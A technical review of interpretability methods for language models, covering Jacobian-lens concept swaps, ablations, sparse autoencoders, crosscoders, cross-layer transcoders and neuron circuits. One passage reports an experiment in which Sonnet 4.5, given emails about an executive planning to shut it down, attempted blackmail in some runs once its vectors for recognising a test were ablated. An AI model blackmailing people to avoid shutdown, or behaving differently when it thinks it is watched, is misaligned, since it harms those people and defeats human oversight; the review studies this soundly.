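The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify a spider without writing the word. In Sonnet 4.5, "spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. With V as the matrix whose columns are the two lens vectors, they computed

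c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the two coefficients that best describe the part of h in the plane of the lens vectors, allowing for any overlap between those vectors. The function σ swaps the coefficients. If h contains 4 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", h′ contains 0.5 and 4, and everything perpendicular to the plane stays the same. Making this change at every token across a range of layers changed the model's top answer from "8" to "6".

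On 50 two-step questions like this, swapping the unstated concept for a random one from the same category produced the answer matching the new concept in 70 per cent of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The swap could change the answer directly if the "spider" vector partly points towards "8" and the "ant" vector towards "6". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the vectors for the answers themselves at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect in earlier layers, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had computed the number. Nanda finds this persuasive, but reports that in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model on which he replicated the main findings, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

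A calculation provides a stricter test, because substituting the same number at different steps should give different answers. For the sum above, replacing 42 with 63 made Sonnet 4.5's top answer 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 made it 133 (63 × 2 + 7), so later layers continued the calculation from the new value. Shih and colleagues looked for the same evidence that a model uses a value when they edited its running state.

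Swaps work better for some concepts than for others. Gurnee and colleagues tested four categories of concept with four questions each. For countries, the questions covered topics such as the capital, language and continent. They applied the same swap to every question in a category. The new concept's answer ranked first in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when they doubled the strength. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between numbers never did. Swaps failed mostly where the original concept's lens vector had low cosine similarity with the activation, so the model may have represented those concepts in other directions.

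### Comparing the J-space component with the remainder

These experiments show that lens vectors can change an answer, but other directions for the same concept might work equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors without the lens. For each concept, they took the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component made of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The J-space component held a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance.

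In the test, the model selected an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Gurnee and colleagues replaced that item with another using either the J-space components or the remainders, after rescaling every change to the same size. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials with the components, 5 per cent with the remainders and 88 per cent with pure lens vectors.

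Rescaling makes the comparison fair per unit of length but changes the natural proportions. If 6.5 per cent of a vector's squared length is in the J-space, that component is about a quarter as long as the remainder, so rescaling both to the same length enlarges it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The test therefore doesn't measure how much each part contributes when nobody intervenes. The task also favours the J-space, since lens vectors are by definition the directions that make the model say particular words.

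Two-step questions are a better test because the swapped concept never appears in the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector for each unstated concept from other prompts that implied it. The J-space component accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping this component redirected the answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts, about the same rate as swapping pure lens vectors. Swapping the rest of the vector redirected it in 28 per cent. They report no rescaling for this test, so the J-space component had the larger effect despite being smaller.

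The remainder's 28 per cent is substantial, but it fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values throughout. Most of the remainder's effect therefore seems to depend on later layers converting the remainder into J-space content.

### What ablation impairs and spares

Gurnee and colleagues also removed many lens vectors at once. They zeroed the activation's projection onto each of the ten most active lens vectors, at each token and across a range of layers. They excluded the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply stop the model from giving its answer. They used three strengths of ablation, each covering a different range of layers.

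| Little affected, even by the strongest ablation | Reduced to well below the level of the intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Sentiment classification | Two-step questions (near zero) |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions answered in free text |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarising |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

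The sentiment result shows that the model can classify a text without its most active lens vectors. It may use a sentiment direction that the lens doesn't find, or lens vectors outside the top ten. Performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in the text it had written.

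The ablation removed ten vectors per token at some layers, and free-text trivia answers got much worse. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), therefore goes too far when it describes the experiment as deleting the J-space entirely and when it lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve it. Multiple-choice questions also test knowledge, so part of the contrast may come from the form of the answer, since choosing between four options needs less information than producing a name.

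A more controlled experiment kept the text the same and changed only the task. The model read one of eight passages, such as one in Spanish, and Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens coordinates. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French." When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when continuing the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

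"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, although the swap affected only some of them. So even a lens built from causal effects can show a word that the model isn't using for its current task, because the lens averages those effects over other texts. Researchers have to test each task separately to find out whether the model is using the word.

A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. For example, models track how many characters a line contains so that they can break it at the right place. In 11 passages, almost no number words appeared in the lens when the model only had to continue the text, but they did appear when it had to state the count. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed one stated answer from 46 to 65, but didn't change where the model broke its lines.

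### What the lens misses

The lens has vectors only for single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it appears as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues tried an extension, the *template lens*, which averages the activations just before a word in passages written to lead up to it. From this mean μ_w they compute

(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over passages for all the words, and λ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. Apart from λ, this is the formula that Marks and Tegmark derived for a logistic-regression probe. It can read "blackmail" directly, and swapping the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But it describes which activations precede a word and doesn't measure what they cause. Like the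 tuned lens, it sometimes gives the final answer too early.

Even when each concept is a single word, a ranked list doesn't show how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear whether the model is computing the number of legs on a spider or processing text about eight spiders.

Averaging over contexts favours directions that affect the output in many kinds of text, which makes one vector usable across prompts. But Nanda points out that if only one part of the network writes a concept and only one other part reads it, they may use a direction that no other part uses, and the average could miss it. He also expects the lens to produce many false positives, and considers its errors more serious for interventions than for reading. An ablation removes only part of the concept, and steering adds the vector's errors along with the concept.

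Nanda is especially cautious about experiments in which the edited model writes a long text. In one, Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs and mentioned a test in 3 per cent. They conclude that recognising the test had helped to prevent blackmail. Nanda objects that the ablation may simply have kept the model from writing such words, and that their absence may then have changed the rest of its reasoning. He still expects some real effect.

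Nanda accepts the central claim that models keep intermediate results in a space that the J-lens partly reveals, but he is not convinced that this space has all the finer properties attributed to it. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them when auditing models. Gurnee and colleagues liken the J-space to the shared "workspace" in one theory of human consciousness, but take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

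## Feature dictionaries that cover several layers

A feature dictionary is not limited to concepts that a single token can express, whereas the J-lens can miss concepts that no single token expresses. Training finds the dictionary's directions from the activations alone. Researchers then work out what each direction responds to, mainly by reading the texts on which it is most active.

### A sparse autoencoder at one layer

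A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned vectors. In the version that *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes, an encoder turns an activation h into a list f of feature activations, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation ĥ:

f = ReLU(Mh + b)

ĥ = Mᵀf

The matrix M has a row for each feature, and usually has more rows than h has coordinates. Training minimises

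‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ f_i

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises each active feature, so most entries of f end up at zero. Later versions train separate encoder and decoder matrices, so the direction used to detect a feature can differ from the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction.

The penalty also determines which description training favours when several fit equally well. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation (3, 3) can be written as 3 units of each of the first two vectors, with a penalty of 6α, or as 4.24 units of the third, with a penalty of 4.24α. Training therefore favours the third vector, whether or not the model uses it as a single concept.

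An autoencoder trained at layer 12 gives no information about layer 13. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, illustrate the problem with two features that persist through five layers and a third that the model computes from them at the third and fourth of those layers. Separate autoencoders would list 13 features, most of them copies, where three would do. Researchers have tried four remedies, which differ in what may change from layer to layer:

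| Method | Can a feature's direction change with depth? | Can its activation change with depth? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching separate autoencoders | Yes, if the match survives | Yes |
| One autoencoder for all layers | No | Yes |
| Crosscoder | Yes | No |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Yes | No |

### Matching features between layers

The simplest remedy is to train an autoencoder at each layer and pair up the features afterwards. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) pairs them by comparing the autoencoders' weights, without running any text. It looks for the one-to-one pairing that makes the paired vectors as similar as possible overall. Between layers 19 and 20 of the model it tested, comparing decoder vectors worked about as well as comparing encoders and decoders together, while comparing encoder vectors alone worked poorly. One likely reason is that an encoder vector must not be activated by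 the other features at its layer, so it can change when those features change.

One-to-one pairing can separate a feature from its closest counterpart. Suppose layer A has decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and layer B has (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). The closest vector to (1, 0) is (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.8. But pairing them leaves (0, 1) with (0.6, −0.8), whose cosine is −0.8, for a total of 0. The opposite pairing has a total of 1.2, so the method, which maximises the total, chooses it. One-to-one pairing also assigns partners to features that exist at only one of the two layers.

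Researchers can instead correlate feature activations over a set of texts, which works even if the direction has rotated. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes another option, which estimates how strongly a feature in one layer would activate a feature in a later layer by multiplying the first feature's decoder vector by the second's encoder vector.

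*Analyze Feature Flow* also cites earlier work which found that most features in the residual stream change relatively little across layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tested whether features with similar directions also keep their meaning, by comparing automatically generated descriptions of matched features. In GPT-2, the descriptions' similarity was 0.682 for pairs with very similar directions and 0.157 for pairs without. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 0.61 and 0.32. The paper mainly studies features for single tokens, whose identity is available to the model from the start, so more abstract concepts may behave differently.

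A failed match between layers is only weak evidence that a feature has disappeared. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points, then paired their features as closely as possible. In Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features had a close counterpart in the other run, though the proportion was higher for smaller models and smaller dictionaries. Since two runs at one layer can differ this much, many unmatched features between two layers may reflect how the autoencoders were trained rather than a change in the model.

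### One autoencoder for all layers

Training a single autoencoder removes the need for matching. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, gave one autoencoder the activations from every layer, as separate training examples. Instead of charging for active features, it keeps only the k largest feature activations, usually 32, and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the unexplained share of the variance,

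‖h − ĥ‖² / Var(h)

together with a small term that brings unused features back into use. Dividing by the variance keeps the longer activations of deeper layers from dominating.

Lawson and colleagues expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. To test this, they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over the layers, using the variance of the layer number. If a feature is active only at layer 4 for one token and only at layer 8 for another, equally strongly, the variance is 0 for each token but 4 for the two tokens together.

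A typical feature in the autoencoders was active at only a few layers for any one token, though which layers varied from token to token. Over 10 million tokens, the variance in the layer at which a feature was active averaged 54 to 88 per cent of the variance for all features together, so most features were active at a wide range of layers. For a single token, the variance was only about 1 to 10 per cent of the feature's own total.

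This doesn't show that concepts vanish after a layer or two. Each feature has the same decoder vector at all layers, so when a concept's direction rotates, a different feature has to represent the concept. A feature also counts as inactive if it drops from 32nd to 33rd place, even if its component is still in the stream.

To allow for rotation, Lawson and colleagues used the tuned lens to map every layer into coordinates closer to the final layer's. The spread for single tokens increased, as they had expected, but the spread over many tokens fell to around 40 per cent. Rotation therefore seems to explain part of the result, but the tuned lens is an imperfect correction because it may add what later layers usually compute.

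They first tried joining the activations from all layers into one long vector, but abandoned this because a single set of feature activations can't show how a feature's activity changes with depth. Crosscoders have the same limitation, but they allow a feature's direction to change from layer to layer.

### Crosscoders: one activation, several directions

A crosscoder computes one list of feature activations from all the layers together and uses it to reconstruct each of them:

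f = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc(l) h(l) + b)

ĥ(l) = W_dec(l) f + b(l)

Each feature i has a separate decoder vector d_i(l) at every layer l. The loss is

Σ_l ‖h(l) − ĥ(l)‖² + Σ_i f_i Σ_l ‖d_i(l)‖

Multiplying f_i by the lengths of the decoder vectors prevents training from avoiding the charge by making f_i smaller and the vectors longer.

Suppose a sentiment feature has decoder vectors (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) at three successive layers. The cosine is 0.6 between the first and second vectors, 0.8 between the second and third, and 0 between the first and third. If a mildly positive review gives the feature an activation of f = 2, the feature contributes (2, 0), (1.2, 1.6) and (0, 2) at the three layers. For a review with f = 4, all three contributions double.

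The encoder can recover the shared activation from all three layers. If each encoder vector is a third of the corresponding decoder vector, the encoder computes (2 + 2 + 2)/3 = 2. An autoencoder with one direction for all layers would need several features to describe these contributions. For instance, projecting the three contributions onto a feature fixed at (1, 0) would give 2, 1.2 and 0.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so the layers share a good deal of information that one set of features can describe. But at large training budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the autoencoders to reach the same loss.

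Most features had decoder vectors that were longest at one layer and shorter before and after it. The decline was often gradual, and many features had substantial vectors at most or all layers. Their directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but they still drifted considerably, even where the vectors remained long. This agrees with the rotation that Henry and Oskin measured for concepts they had chosen in advance. Passive transport through the skip connection would leave a direction unchanged, so it can't fully explain these results.

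Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP block and on the block's output. Some features were present only before the block, some only in its output, and some in both. For features in both, the direction before the block and the direction in the output had a low positive correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLP blocks pass on many features but represent them along a different direction. They describe all these findings as preliminary.

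A crosscoder can't show at which layer a concept appears in a particular text. The lengths of its decoder vectors are the same for every text, and the activation f depends on all layers. If the model represents obvious praise at layer 5 but subtle praise only at layer 12, a single crosscoder feature for praise would have the same decoder vector lengths in both cases.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

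Autoencoders and crosscoders of this kind reconstruct activations, so they don't explain how the model computes one feature from another. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP block's output from its input, using sparse features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, whose features detect something in the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the outputs of the MLP blocks at that layer and all later ones:

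f(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) h(l))

ŷ(l) = Σ_(m≤l) W_dec(m→l) f(m)

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. With y(l) as the real output of the MLP block, training minimises

Σ_l ‖y(l) − ŷ(l)‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_i‖ f_i)

where d_i joins all of feature i's decoder vectors end to end, and λ and c are constants.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 per cent. When the transcoder replaced all the MLP blocks of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model had answered correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence,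 so it left out the easiest predictions.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the part of each MLP output that the replacement misses, as an error term. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The replacement then reproduces the original output exactly, and each feature's input before the threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and error terms. They draw these contributions as arrows in an attribution graph.

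For example, suppose a feature with activation 3 adds the decoder vectors (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1) at two layers, and a later feature has the encoder vector (1, 0.5). The dot products are 0.5 and 1, so the arrow between the features has a strength of 3 × (0.5 + 1) = 4.5. If attention moves information to another token on the way, the calculation also includes the matrices that attention applies.

Paths through the graph are shorter when one feature can replace a chain of copies. On one example prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a path with seven Copenhagen features in a row, and the cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features at layer 1.

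Such chains may exist because activation norms grow with depth in many models. After normalisation, a component that no layer strengthens becomes smaller relative to the rest, so the model has to amplify information that later layers use. If so, a feature persists through repeated computation as well as through the skip connection.

### What intervening on features has confirmed

The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested its predictions by changing features in the original model. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from the player's name and another from the word "sport". Suppressing either group of features greatly reduced the logit for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

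Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the approximate-size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. This is good evidence that the model uses the features in these calculations.

The tests are less demanding than they look because the attention weights stay fixed, which almost guarantees that suppressing a feature has the predicted direct effect on the next one. The informative result is whether the effect continues to a third feature and the output. The researchers also typically reported the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect, and often had to set features to negative values because setting them to zero changed too little.

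In a broader test, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. When the researchers made the same change to the replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged much more over further layers. The graphs are therefore more trustworthy over a few steps than over a path through the whole network.

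They also leave out why the model attends to particular earlier words. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the model copied "Sally" from earlier in the text, but not that it attended to "Sally" because that word followed "Aunt".

### Errors, dictionary size and forced sharing

No dictionary reconstructs the activations completely. Lawson and colleagues' autoencoders missed about 8 to 11 per cent of the variance in Pythia models, 21 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 30 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B. The missing part may include concepts that matter for the output. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled capitals, error terms made up almost all of the graph over the scrambled words, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. A partial graph may still identify a mechanism if an intervention confirms it.

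A dictionary's size affects which features appear in it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives an example with two inputs, cat and dog, each the sum of a shared "pet" vector and its own vector. A dictionary with one feature learns a mixture that is active on both animals. With two features, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no feature is active on both. With three, it learns "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately. A researcher using the two-feature dictionary could wrongly conclude that the model has no general concept of a pet.

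Ameisen and colleagues found a similar problem with 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all 12, and features became more specific as the dictionary grew. To address this, they group related features by hand, which depends on the researcher's judgement. A practical objection is that autoencoder features steered models less well than differences of means in AxBench.

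A crosscoder may also combine concepts that only occur together. Suppose again that layer 5 represents whether a word is pleasant and layer 20 whether the writer liked the film. If the training reviews contain no negation, the two always agree, and one feature with two decoder vectors can describe both. On "not delightful" they disagree, and the shared feature describes at least one layer wrongly. A shared activation is therefore evidence that two representations vary together, but not that the later one derives from the earlier. Only an intervention can test that.

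The penalty determines how strongly training favors sharing a feature across layers. Under the crosscoder loss, one feature with activation 1 and a decoder vector of length 1 at each of three layers has a penalty of 3. Three separate features with the same activation and decoder length, one per layer, also have a total penalty of 3, so sharing only saves space in the dictionary. The cross-layer transcoder uses the length of the joined vector, √3 ≈ 1.73, so the shared feature has a smaller penalty than the three separate ones. If the activations are large enough for the tanh in this penalty to level off near 1, the shared feature's penalty is about a third of the separate features' total.

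*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how a cross-layer transcoder can misrepresent a computation. If a model computes B from A and then C from B, the transcoder can learn features that predict both B and C directly from A, which removes the step from B to C. The paper demonstrates this in a toy model that computes a Boolean (true-or-false) function in known steps. It also reports that, in real language models, cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. Nobody knows the true steps in those cases, so the disagreement doesn't establish which account is wrong.

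Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph hides. The researchers hope that training on the output of every MLP block, rather than only the final prediction, makes such errors less common, but they use interventions to find those that remain.

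Features that a crosscoder finds in only one layer also need to be interpreted with caution. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues trained crosscoders on two models instead of several layers. Features found in only one model tended to be active on many texts and to mix unrelated meanings. If the same happens between layers, such a feature may be a by-product of training rather than a concept that appears only in that layer.

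### Circuits in single neurons

All these dictionaries rest on the belief that the model's neurons, the entries of the hidden vector inside each MLP block, are a poor basis for describing its computations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenge part of this belief. They looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents".

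They tested each set in two ways. Replacing everything outside the set with average values should preserve the logit difference between the right and wrong verbs, and replacing the set itself should remove that difference. A set of about 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests, so the neuron circuits were about as sparse as circuits of autoencoder features.

Earlier comparisons had often used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, which required about 100 times as many units. Like the residual stream's other coordinates, these have no special status. But inside the block, the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, so an arbitrary rotation there would change what the block computes. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a better method for estimating which neurons matter.

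Analysing neurons directly introduces no reconstruction error and requires no extra training. By contrast, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for a 2-billion-parameter model takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI processor. Arora and colleagues also report small sets of neurons that map a city to its state as a step in naming the state's capital. Changing these neurons changed the model's answer.

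But a small circuit isn't necessarily easy to understand, and verb agreement is a narrow task. On Ameisen and colleagues' more varied prompts, both kinds of transcoder did better than neurons on every measure, including automated ratings of how interpretable the units were. The two studies used different methods to trace influence, so they don't directly contradict each other. Each neuron also belongs to only one layer, so a researcher who finds sentiment neurons at layers 10 and 20 still has to establish whether they represent the same thing.

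## Experiments that apply vectors and components at other depths

Because of the skip connection, all layers write into the same coordinates, so a researcher who finds sentiment neurons at layers 10 and 20 can compare the vectors those neurons write. But a high cosine similarity doesn't show that the vectors mean the same thing at both depths, because that depends on how the layers after each one respond. A more direct test is to take a layer, a neuron's output or a steering vector from one depth, apply it at another, and check whether it still has the same effect.

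### Skipping and swapping whole layers

Earlier experiments of this kind moved entire layers. If two neighbouring layers would add F(h) and G(h) to an input h, the model normally computes h + F(h) + G(h + F(h)). Swapping them gives h + G(h) + F(h + G(h)). The two results are the same if neither layer responds to what the other adds.

Suppose F writes half of the first coordinate into the second, and G writes half of the second into the third. In the normal order, (4, 0, 0) becomes (4, 2, 0) and then (4, 2, 1). In the swapped order, G runs while the second coordinate is still 0, so it changes nothing, and F then produces (4, 2, 0). The swap loses only G's contribution, which depended on F's output.

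Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones without retraining. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage, and changes to the middle layers did little. Lad and colleagues proposed that models first combine tokens into larger units, then build features, then assemble a prediction and finally sharpen it.

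In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), Qi Sun and colleagues skipped several middle layers, shuffled them, reversed their order, or ran them in parallel and averaged their outputs, mainly in Llama 2 models. Performance fell gradually in most of these tests, with larger losses on mathematics and reasoning. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one reduced performance far more. So the middle layers seem able to use activations from one another's depths, but they perform different computations.

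Both studies provide indirect evidence about individual concepts, because a model can keep most of its accuracy while one concept is garbled, and a layer that adds very little can be moved anywhere without noticeable effect.

### Moving the output of one neuron

A neuron is a much smaller component to move. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic's Fellows programme, describes an MLP neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. The neuron adds a·w to the residual stream, where a is its activation on the current text and w is its column of the MLP block's second matrix. Training fixes w, so the neuron's output has the same direction for every text.

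In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study what these vectors contribute to the output. They interpret the vectors with the Jacobian lens and test the interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They report that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and conclude that neurons write in an approximately fixed basis.

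One of their examples is neuron 2760 at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which adds "John" both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention John, so a researcher who looked only at the neuron's inputs would miss what the two cases share. The activations that matter here are negative, so the neuron adds a multiple of −w. The same neuron could in principle add opposite vectors on different texts, so any statement about its meaning has to include the sign of the activation.

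It makes sense to ask whether a neuron keeps its meaning only if that meaning is reasonably clear. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older observation that neurons activate on many unrelated texts, because the same word can fit unrelated texts, as in the example of the two Johns.

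The Jacobian formula shows what moving a neuron to another depth should preserve. In the earlier example, two layers each add half of the first coordinate to the second, so an output of (1, 0) becomes (1, 1). If a researcher instead adds the original output just before the third layer, it arrives as (1, 0). Later layers still read the same value from the first coordinate, but the second lacks the 1 that the two skipped layers would have added. A neuron can therefore keep its direct meaning after a move and still have a different overall effect.

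*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports that the residual stream grows several-fold in size over the depth of the network. The same output therefore has less influence at a later layer, so a weak effect there doesn't necessarily mean that its direction has changed meaning.

The phrase "most layers" also allows for exceptions. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the Jacobian lens vectors for words barely resembled the corresponding rows of the output matrix. If Llama is similar, a vector that means "John" at layer 28 would probably not mean "John" at layer 3, and the basis would be fixed only across the middle and late layers.

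The gate-threshold paper also tests how layers use their input. All activations at a layer share a large average component. A neuron's dot product with that average is nearly the same on every text, so it acts as a reference level for the neuron's threshold. In Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, neurons at layer 10 worked almost as well when the mean direction from layer 18 replaced their own layer's as the reference. The mean directions are well estimated, with cosines of 0.94 to 0.99 between separate halves of the documents at each layer measured.

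The paper reports that this interchangeability was specific to Phi-2 and that the relation between layers varied in the other model families. The mean is also common to all texts, so it cancels in a difference of means. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a sentiment direction taken from layer 18 could be used at layer 10.

### How a concept direction can turn while neurons keep their meaning

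Shone and Dunlap's result seems to conflict with the large turns that Henry and Oskin measured in concept directions. The conflict disappears if those directions turn because layers add new material. Since each layer adds its average output difference to the existing difference of means, we can break the total down by neuron:

Δ(m) = Δ(0) + Σ δ_i w_i + (the attention blocks' part)

The sum covers all neurons before layer m, and δ_i is neuron i's average activation on texts with the concept minus its average on texts without it. The formula needs an extra factor for models that normalise each block's output before adding it. Each output vector w_i is fixed, but the sum can change direction from layer to layer because each layer adds neurons with different output vectors.

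Suppose an early neuron responds to pleasant words and writes (1, 0, 0). A middle neuron responds to the writer's approval and writes (0, 1, 0). A late neuron prepares a recommendation and writes (0, 0, 1). If their average activations differ by 2, 3 and 6 between praise and criticism, the difference of means goes through

(2, 0, 0), then (2, 3, 0), then (2, 3, 6)

The cosine is 0.55 between the first and second vectors and 2/7 ≈ 0.29 between the first and last. A cosine of 0.29 is about the average Henry found between the two ends of a zone, even though no neuron in the example has changed its meaning and the original component still has length 2.

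The formula holds for any transformer with this design, including one whose later layers respond quite differently to the same vector, so it is not evidence for this explanation by itself. Moving neurons provides the information that the formula lacks by showing how later layers respond to w.

A layer that rotates the entire space would produce a different result. Suppose the first coordinate stands for praise and the second for formality, and that each layer multiplies activations by

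I + J = [[1, −0.5], [0.5, 1]]

After three layers, (1, 0) has become (0.25, 1.38), and after four it is (−0.44, 1.5). Praise now lies mainly along the second coordinate, so later layers must use that coordinate to detect it. If a researcher moved a praise neuron's output (1, 0) four layers deeper, it would act mostly as a sign of casual writing. Neurons that keep their meaning over most layers are evidence against this kind of sustained turning in a single plane.

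Oskin's finding that one shared rotation per layer fits well is harder to dismiss, although it comes from much smaller models. The rotations at successive layers may lie in unrelated planes, in which case a moved vector would gradually lose its original meaning without systematically taking on that of another concept. How much it would lose over ten layers has to be tested experimentally, because it can't be inferred from the cosine between neighbouring layers.

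The relocation experiments therefore test one premise of the explanation, that written vectors keep their meaning. The other premise is that new material accounts for most of the measured turn. Testing it would require computing δ_i w_i for every neuron on Henry's contrastive pairs, adding the attention blocks' contributions, and comparing how much new material arrives with how much of the old component later layers cancel. Henry's published cosines cannot separate these two effects. The explanation is plausible and consistent with both results, but it remains an inference from separate experiments until someone makes this measurement on the same model and texts.

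### Training a separate vector at each layer

Researchers can also compare depths by examining what the best vector at each layer does. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors to improve the mathematical reasoning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-It. In each run, they added one vector at one layer and kept the model's own parameters fixed.

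They trained the vectors by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and they compared each answer's reward with the average for that problem. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the correct answers more likely with a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones less likely with a weight of 0.25. Nothing in this procedure requires the vector to represent a named concept or to resemble the vector at any other layer.

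For most layers, training a vector at that layer alone improved average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Several of these vectors did as well as vectors trained at all layers together when the model always chose its most likely next token, but none did with random sampling. Sinii and colleagues infer that training a single vector can find the right mechanism, but that the vector alone can't concentrate the model's predictions enough for sampling.

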